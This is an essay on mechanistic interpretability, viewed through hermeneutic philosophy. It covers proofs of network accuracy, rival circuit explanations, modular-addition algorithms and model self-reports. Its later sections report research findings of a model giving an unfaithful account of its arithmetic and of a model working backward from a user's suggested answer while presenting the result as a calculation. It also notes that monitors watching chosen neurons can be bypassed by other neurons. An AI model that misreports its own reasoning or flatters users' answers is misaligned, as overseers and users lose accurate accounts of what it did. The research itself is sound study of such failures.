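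The program returns a correct percentage even if it is given a false account. The percentage will be low in that case, because the idealised network will be far from the real one. A record of the program's run is a mathematical proof whose length is proportional to the running time.

Trying every pair also yields a proof but requires no understanding. For a group with N members and a network with m neurons, it takes about m × N³ steps, because there are N² pairs and, for each pair, each of the m neurons contributes to N scores. A program can skip most of this work only if the account justifies treating many cases alike. With Wu and colleagues' account, a single run of the idealised network is enough for the second step, and the whole program takes about m × N² steps.

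This is why a shorter proof indicates a better account, as long as it proves nearly as much. Being short is not enough, since a program that always returns a bound of "at least 0%" is very fast and never wrong. The method thus combines several of the criteria, because a tight bound requires a faithful account and a short proof requires one that compresses the network. A claim about what a neuron "really" represents doesn't improve the account by this measure if it neither tightens the bound nor shortens the proof.

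### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting points. Checking every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. A program based on their own explanation of the networks took 0.75 seconds on average and proved that accuracy was at least 50.4% on average. A program based on the coset explanation could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any of the networks.

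The average of 50.4% is misleading because the proved accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. It was at least 95% for 45 networks.

The researchers also inspected the weights and found that their account didn't fit 45 of the networks, though not the same 45. In some, the neurons did not all measure height along the same direction, and these networks had a worse loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck on a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The average proved accuracy for the 55 networks without either problem was 91.7%. Together, the averages imply that practically all the success came from these 55, so about ten networks seemed to fit the account but still didn't get a strong bound.

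Wu and colleagues identified the two problems by investigating networks for which the proof had failed, so the 91.7% makes the account look slightly better than it is. But the failures are the best argument for the method, because they showed the researchers that they didn't understand nearly half the networks. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had described, and practically all of them multiplied shuffles perfectly, so someone who had checked only those things would have concluded that a single account covered them all.

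The coset account's 0% result doesn't refute it. Researchers have to make choices when they turn an informal account into a program, and wherever the account leaves something unspecified, the program must assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They were also testing a rival to their own account, so it would be useful for a defender of the coset account to try writing a better program. Ricoeur's comparison with a court applies here, because each side should have its own advocate.

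The explanatory virtues also conflict in this case. The two earlier accounts have more scope because the patterns they describe occur in every network. Wu and colleagues' account is more precise and harder to vary, and it unifies the other two, but it covers only about half the networks. The broader accounts may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what such networks have in common, but anyone who has to vouch for a particular network should prefer the proof.

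### Why such proofs have not reached large models

These networks have one hidden layer, and S5 has so few pairs that anyone can measure the networks' accuracy without a proof by trying every pair. The method would be much more valuable for a large language model, because no one could try all its possible inputs, but the obstacles grow quickly with a network's size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, one of whom also worked on the S5 networks, recommended the method in 2025 as promising because it takes account of many explanatory virtues at once.

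The main obstacle to proving such a bound is the part of the network that an account leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that small errors without any apparent structure add up and make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose that 10,000 components each differ from the idealised version by up to 0.001, in either direction. If the differences are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 0.1 or less (0.001 times the square root of 10,000). But a proof can't assume that they are unrelated, so it has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. If the correct answer leads by a margin of 3, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof can't establish that. In a network with many layers, each layer can also magnify the errors of the one before.

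A proof of accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer, which exists for every pair of shuffles but not for most requests to a chatbot. Researchers could try to prove something narrower, such as that a model never produces a certain kind of output, but they would still need to explain what prevents it. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that study the largest models have moved away from seeking the complete explanations that such proofs require.

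The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, instead looks for what it calls heuristic arguments, an approach it has continued to develop since 2025. Researchers using these arguments treat the unexplained differences as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, so in the example they would estimate the error at about 0.1 rather than 10. A new argument can overturn this estimate, so the approach lacks the guarantee that made the proofs for S5 so convincing.

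## When several interpretations fit the same network

A proof that a network is accurate doesn't rule out that someone with a different account could have proved the same thing. When two accounts of a network have both passed every test so far, they can stand to each other in three ways:

- More evidence could separate them. The two explanations of the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes are rivals of this kind.
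- Both are true, at different levels. A chess program may be protecting its queen and also be choosing the move with the highest score.
- They contradict each other, and no possible evidence could separate them.

Several well-known claims about plurality in hermeneutics and philosophy seem to conflict mainly because they concern different items on this list.

### Gadamer, Ricoeur, Quine and Hirsch

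Gadamer wrote in *Truth and Method* that we understand differently, if we understand at all. He was opposing Schleiermacher's hope that an interpreter might understand an author better than the author did. Gadamer thought that understanding a text includes applying it to one's own situation, as a judge applies an old statute to a new case. Two judges a century apart can reach different results from the same statute without either misreading it. His thesis therefore mainly concerns accounts that can all be true because they answer different questions, and it doesn't support contradictory answers to the same question.

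In *The Conflict of Interpretations* (1969), Ricoeur uses *Oedipus Rex* as an example of a text with rival readings. Freud thought the play moves us because it acts out wishes we had as children. Ricoeur thought it is also about a king who insists on finding the truth about a crime and discovers the truth about himself. He accepted both readings and wanted to work out how much each one explains. He thought rival readings often stop conflicting once their defenders no longer claim to explain everything.

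W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is more radical. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing can't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to suit either reading. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

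*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Quine's related idea of underdetermination to neural networks. Underdetermination means that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, though one of them may still be true. But researchers have every weight of a network and can intervene on it as often as they like, so less can remain hidden than in most sciences. If two explanations predicted the same result for every possible intervention, it would be hard to say what fact they differed on, and the case would look more like Quine's two manuals.

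Hirsch used Wordsworth's poem to argue against pluralists that incompatible readings can't both be correct. This is a good reply to anyone who takes Gadamer's thesis as permission to accept every reading. It is less effective against Quine, who denied that there is always a fact about which reading is correct. It also helps only if we know that the readings are incompatible, which is often the hardest thing to find out with networks.

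### Two ways to compute XOR

The logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One can compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a":

| a | b | a or b | both | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
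| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures always give the same output, so nobody can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone, but their intermediate values differ. Suppose a researcher runs a network on a = 1, b = 0 and replaces one intermediate value with its value from a = 0, b = 1. If the network computes "a or b, but not both", the output should not change, because each intermediate value is the same for both inputs. If it computes "a without b, or b without a", replacing the value of "a without b" leaves both intermediate values at 0, and the output should change from 1 to 0.

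Here is a network with two neurons, u and v, that computes XOR:

u = a + b  v = a + b − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative  output = 3u − 4v

Each neuron has the same activation for both inputs that contain a single 1, so this network doesn't compute "a without b". But it is still unclear which neuron does what. The activation of u is 0, 1 or 2, so u means "a or b" if we count everything above 0 as "yes", and "both" if we count only the highest value. The same is true of v, whose activation is 0, 0.5 or 1.5. So u could be "a or b" and v "both", or the other way round, and each reading fits every activation.

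We can decide between these interpretations by intervening on v. When both inputs are 1, v is 1.5 and the output is 0. If we replace v with 0.5, its value when only one input is 1, the output rises to 4, which we can count as 1. This is what should happen if v means "both". If v meant "a or b", the output should not have changed, because "a or b" is true whether one input is 1 or both are. In this small case, Hirsch's advice to keep looking for evidence works.

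### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to enumerate its circuits. They then searched for explanations in two directions.

In one search, they started from the network. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether.

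In the other search, they started from two candidate procedures for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested every match by copying activations from one input to another, as in the example above, and called a match perfect if the output always changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

The figure of 45,500 overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can contain two copies of a mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits might also fail the test of completeness. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed an intervention test and differ even in the algorithm.

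The problem grew with the size of the networks. When the researchers trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for interpreting language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

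### Different circuits in language models

Some of these differing interpretations come from the methods researchers use to find circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task, in which a model that has received "A B C D" and later "A B C" should continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran the circuit search three times on each of five Pythia models for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

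The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this doesn't show that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections that the search had found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words from the same band produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues think that many sets of connections can do the same job and that the search picks one of them, partly by chance. They also trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected that difference, so the negative result isn't simply due to insensitive tests.

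In other cases, several interpretations still fit after testing. In an example from Goodfire, Cammarata's company, the language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. He used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a simpler question that covers only the first step. For the riddle, the simpler question was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

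In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to make the model prefer "Simba". Among the questions where the whole group of 12 neurons could change the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same for 3 out of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 out of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 out of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after seeing some of the results.

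These subsets conflict only if someone claims that one of them is *the* place where the model stores the answer. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a modest claim about each subset can be true. Copying activations from an unrelated question also considerably lowered the model's preference for the right answer, so Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the answer to the first step.

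### How free a translation may be

The test that Méloux and colleagues used for algorithms belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if there is a translation, called an alignment map, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that changing one has the same effect as making the matching change in the other. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but causal abstraction doesn't require this.

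Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the framework becomes trivial. If a network solves a task, any algorithm for that task can be mapped onto it perfectly. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
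- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

To see why, we can think of the map as a codebook. Each input produces its own activations, so the codebook can list, for each set of activations, the input that produced it and the intermediate value the algorithm would compute for that input. When a researcher swaps one of these values for another, the codebook gives a set of activations that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The codebook then contains every step of the algorithm. Quine's linguist can similarly keep almost any translation of "gavagai" by changing the translation of enough other words.

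Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, the model had to complete sentences with the right name, like the sentence about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2. The intermediate value in Sutter and colleagues' algorithm records whether the names come in the same order the second time. They used Pythia models of four sizes, and only the larger two learned the task. But nonlinear maps could align the algorithm perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were random. With a linear map, the alignment improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

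So finding *some* map that makes an account fit is hardly evidence for the account. But the map has to be learned from examples, so researchers can detect a codebook by testing the map on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names it had not been trained on, it did badly. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new names too. They suggest that generalisation of this kind should play a crucial part in such studies.

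Allowing only linear maps is a simpler remedy, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model, so the assumption is a reasonable starting point. But *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks that need more flexible maps.

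### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about features. Their training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, on the same layer of a small Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order but different seeds.

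They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both the direction used to detect it and the direction used to reconstruct activations from it closely matched its partner's. Only 42% were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

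One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well, so the unshared features were not all noise. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Shared features tended to be easier to describe, however. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, so the amount of disagreement depends on the method.

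Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. Their position is close to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* discusses. On this view, people can use a theory's predictions without believing its claims about things they can't observe. The view suits whole dictionaries better than individual features, since researchers can amplify the feature for country names, for example, and test whether the model uses it. But they can't infer from a single dictionary that a feature missing from it is also missing from the model.

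### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned modular addition with 113 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that it added angles as if on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues then trained similar networks with 59 numbers and found that some seemed to work differently.

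In both accounts, the network places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the vector

Eₐ = (cos wa, sin wa)

where w is the angle between successive numbers. (A network usually has several circles, each with its own w.) The accounts differ in the score that the network gives to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. To add the angles, a clock network has to multiply parts of the two vectors, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. A pizza network only adds the vectors, and the extra factor in its score comes from this step:

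Eₐ + E_b = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The vector in the last brackets has length 1, so the length of the sum is 2|cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°, and the sum of the vectors for 1 and 3 has length 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4 on this clock, but they are opposite each other on the circle, so their vectors cancel and the answer can't be read from the sum.

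The direction of the sum lies halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 3 it points to 2 o'clock, and for 7 and 9 to 8 o'clock, although the answer is 4 both times. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which explains the name "pizza". The network can treat the two slices alike by using absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which has the same value for opposite directions.

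Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. One had ordinary attention, the part of a language model that controls how much information moves between positions, which makes multiplication possible. The other had fixed attention. The researchers measured both on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the score of the right answer depends less on a − b. The network with ordinary attention got 0.85 and the other got 0.17. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as one would expect if opposite numbers cancel. The accuracy of the other network, reduced in the same way, didn't depend on a − b.

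### One algorithm, one geometry

Two papers from 2025, by largely the same group of researchers, argue that the difference is less deep than it looked. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each fact, but only 10 fits both.

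The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller divisors like 7 and 13. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar, but only approximately. Each neuron is active for a range of answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is the one that falls within the ranges on all the circles. They proved that the number of circles needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and their trained networks fitted this. The exact cosets in Stander and colleagues' account of networks that combine shuffles are a special case of these ranges. McCracken and colleagues see clock and pizza as two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

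Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and say that the clock "does not occur naturally". They first observe that the input to a first-layer neuron is roughly a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. They then prove that if the two waves are shifted by the same amount in every neuron, the neurons together represent only the sum Eₐ + E_b, which is the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the neurons represent *a* and *b* separately, which is not the clock either.

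They then measured hundreds of trained networks. The shifts were mostly equal with both fixed and ordinary attention. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published had the pizza's geometry in its first layer. Only networks that received the two vectors side by side clearly kept a and b apart.

The abstract algorithm describes networks at a level where the clock and pizza accounts agree, a move Ricoeur might have recommended, but it leaves open which account describes a given network. The claim about geometry is an attempt to settle that question, because it implies that the clock account is wrong about the first layer of the networks it was meant to describe. The evidence for this is good. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention have an additional part that depends on a + b, as a clock would need. They also find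 that one of Zhong and colleagues' measures still separates the two types of network on average, though not in every case.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes two algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues deliberately defined the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the geometry inside the networks. Two networks can be alike in one respect and differ in the other. Someone who wants to know what networks that learn modular addition have in common can use the abstract algorithm. They can't use it to predict which sums a network will get wrong if only one circle is left, and the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differed in which sums they got wrong in that case.

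### What plurality costs

A claim to understand a network is not weakened by another account that is true at a different level, as long as the person making the claim is clear about which questions it answers. For example, "the network approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem" and "the network adds two vectors" can both be part of understanding it.

Rival interpretations are a more serious problem for a claim to understand a network when a test could separate them. By the standard proposed earlier, understanding a behaviour includes being able to work out how it would change in new cases. If two interpretations fit everything so far but disagree about the next intervention, a researcher with no reason to prefer one can't yet do this. The same problem arises for the XOR network with 159 perfect matches wherever those matches imply different results for an untried intervention.

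If no test could ever separate two accounts, they would always make the same predictions about what the network would do. Both would be equally useful for predicting and controlling it, and people would only have to give up the claim that the network *really* works in one of the two ways. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. None of the cases above has clearly reached this point. The dictionaries from different seeds come closest, because researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a feature apart from how useful it is.

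Safety researchers often need to know whether they have found the only mechanism or one of several. Suppose a team finds four neurons that can change a model's answer and sets up a monitor to watch them. If four other neurons can produce the same change, the monitor may miss it when they do, even though everything the team believes about the first four is true.

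## When a machine gives the account

People worked out the rival accounts of modular addition, but language models now write many interpretations of networks, describing either their own workings or parts of another network. Readers have to decide how far to trust these interpretations, and whether anyone understands the network if no person has worked through it.

### Faith and suspicion

In *Freud and Philosophy* (1965), Ricoeur contrasted two attitudes to what people say. Someone with a hermeneutics of faith assumes the words express something meaningful and tries to recover it, as a historian of religion might try to grasp what a prayer means to those who say it. Someone with a hermeneutics of suspicion looks for what produced the stated meaning.

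Ricoeur called Marx, Nietzsche and Freud the masters of suspicion. If a factory owner argues that low wages teach thrift, Marx would ask whose interests the argument serves, and Freud would ask about wishes the owner doesn't know he has. They thought people could be wrong about their own minds, so the owner may be sincere. Ricoeur didn't regard the three as sceptics, since each claimed to have a way of finding out what was really going on. He thought interpreters needed both suspicion and a willingness to listen.

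### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In the 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread article that also described the Texas experiment, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

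When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

An intervention supports part of the researchers' account. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation, where it had to add the volume number to the year before the journal began. When they replaced that feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

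A reader with Ricoeur's faith can take the model's explanation as a good reason why 95 is correct. But the explanation seems to be false as a report of how the model reached 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. This is an unusual kind of suspicion, because the explanation taught in schools is the usual one to write, and nothing here corresponds to the factory owner's interest in believing his own argument.

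Another of their examples is closer to what Ricoeur had in mind. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate, by 5. The user said they had got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning ended at those instead. But when the problem used the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root of 64 and got 8 whatever the user suggested, so someone who distrusted all written reasoning would have been wrong about that case.

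### What the suspicious reader has to know

To show that a self-description is false, a researcher needs another source of information about what happened. Šekrst and Geld discuss a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the pictures afterward. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that something was wrong because they had their own record of the choice, whereas Freud had no such record of his patients' wishes.

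For addition, the "record" is itself a disputed interpretation of the network. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at successive stages of its training. Probes could read from its activations whether a column of a sum received a carry. Dalton then tried to change the carry so that only the matching digit of the answer would change. Copying whole activations never produced the complete expected answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced it for 1.6% of 64 test pairs at an early stage and 12.5% at the final one.

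The carry may be spread over many places, Dalton may have intervened in the wrong ones, or the model may not use carries as a separate step. Olmo and Haiku are different models, but the result is a reason not to assume that we already know how a model adds. The claim that a model didn't carry is a claim about mechanism, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that it did. For Haiku, the evidence favours the parallel paths, although an attribution graph can be incomplete.

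The timing of the account also matters. Haiku explained itself after answering, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Dalton had Olmo write out its working first, then blocked its attention to individual statements. After the final stage of training, blocking statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking random ones, so in that setting the written carry was part of the computation.

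### Whether models can report on themselves

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey sets out four requirements for a genuine self-report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output, and it must represent the state as its own. Lindsey didn't test the last requirement directly.

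In the main experiment, Lindsey derived a vector for a known concept, added it to a model's activations, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the public Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

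Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported an injection on those trials too. The Claude models weren't available for this test, so Lindsey's result may have another explanation but hasn't been refuted. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict facts about their own activations, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the input words.

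Training can improve self-description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what activates directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. They scored descriptions of features by their similarity to reference descriptions, and descriptions of whole activations by how well another model could use them to predict activity:

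| Model writing the descriptions | Features (out of 100) | Whole activations (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model described itself better than a much larger model did, especially on whole activations. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, described it equally well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals, which a different model can also have. The reference descriptions were themselves machine-written and covered only what activates a feature.

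*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closer to supplying the independent record that a suspicious reading requires. The researchers trained a model to choose products for 100 invented characters, each with hidden weights for attributes such as price and noise. They never trained it to state those weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

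They then tested whether the same parts of the network mattered for both choosing and reporting. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This check doesn't require anyone to read the reports, but it has worked only in a narrow setting where the researchers knew which models were accurate.

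Other results are mixed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after the behaviour of models trained to explain it has changed, they can describe the new behaviour better than the explanations they were trained on do. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predict that of other models. That test may be unfair, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so there may be nothing inside the network to report.

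### One model describes another's neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out their procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
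3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is perfect.

Most scores were low. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8.

Even a high score can mislead. The test excerpts often include five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points out that a predictor can gain credit just for telling the two kinds apart. Suppose a neuron's activations are 2, 6, 2, 6 on the four words of one excerpt and 0 on all four words of another. A predictor that answers 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gets a correlation of 0.82 without identifying which words activate the neuron most. If only one word in the first excerpt activates the neuron, the same predictions get 0.38. The paper therefore counts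 a score as evidence for a description only if the score is higher than such shortcuts achieve and loses that advantage when someone swaps in a description of something else.

Later researchers added simpler tests. In detection, a model reads a description of a neuron and judges whether a passage activates it. In another test, a model uses the description to write new activating examples. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that detection penalises descriptions that are too narrow and is lenient towards slightly broad ones, while the writing test does roughly the opposite. If a neuron responds to Japanese cities, the description "Tokyo" would miss many activating passages in detection, and "places" would lead the model to write about Paris in the writing test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices about the details of the procedure.

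For the Goodfire study of November 2026, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that experimented on a neuron before describing it. They evaluated the descriptions in four ways:

- Detection: a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Mode classification: for a neuron with several roles, or modes, the question is which one is at work in a passage.
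- Simulation: the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Input synthesis: from the description, the judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as broad as "places in Asia" would also separate Japanese cities from most random text. Input synthesis guards against overly broad descriptions, since they would give the judge little idea what to write. Simulation is the most demanding of the tests with a reported result, because the network must run on the predicted values, and mistakes do more damage where the neuron matters more.

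None of these three results shows that a description correctly states what a neuron contributes. The machine-written description that left out "John" in Shone and Dunlap's work came from a 2024 collection covering all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a sample of those neurons, the machine-written descriptions scored slightly higher than human ones (0.61 against 0.55). Šekrst and Geld note that Bills and colleagues had already warned that a description may capture something merely correlated with what a neuron detects, and so may fail on different data.

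A good score shows that one model could use another model's text to predict a neuron's activity. The models can write and use the text without a person reading it.

### Who understands

Gadamer held that applying a text to a situation is part of understanding it from the start. Some Protestant theologians had treated application as a separate step, when a preacher who has understood and explained a passage tells the congregation what it means for them. Gadamer gives the example of a judge applying an old statute to a new case. In another of his examples, someone who refuses an order has understood it because they know what obeying it would mean in their situation, while someone who could only repeat the order would not have understood it.

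This suggests an argument against counting machine-written descriptions as understanding. Whoever understands something must be able to apply it to their own situation, which a stored description can't do by itself. So if no person has grasped the description, nobody yet understands what it describes, however well it scores. Razeghi (2026) takes a similar position on the use of language models in law and education in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*. Razeghi reserves understanding for people who are situated in history and accountable for their interpretations, and treats a model's interpretation as a proposal until a person takes it up.

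However, machines already use such descriptions. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for detecting harmful text, partly based on their descriptions. A follower of Gadamer can reply that this isn't application in Gadamer's sense, because the agent has no situation of its own in which the result matters. That reply assumes that understanding requires a stake in the result as well as the ability to get new cases right.

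The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that people can divide the work of knowing something. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked all of it. Hardwig thought we must say either that a person can know the result by trusting the others, or that the group knows it although no member does. Otherwise, much of what modern science has established is known by no one. Similarly, one researcher might understand how a model adds, another what its training data contain, and a third how reliable the tests are. Together, they could explain a mistake that none could explain alone.

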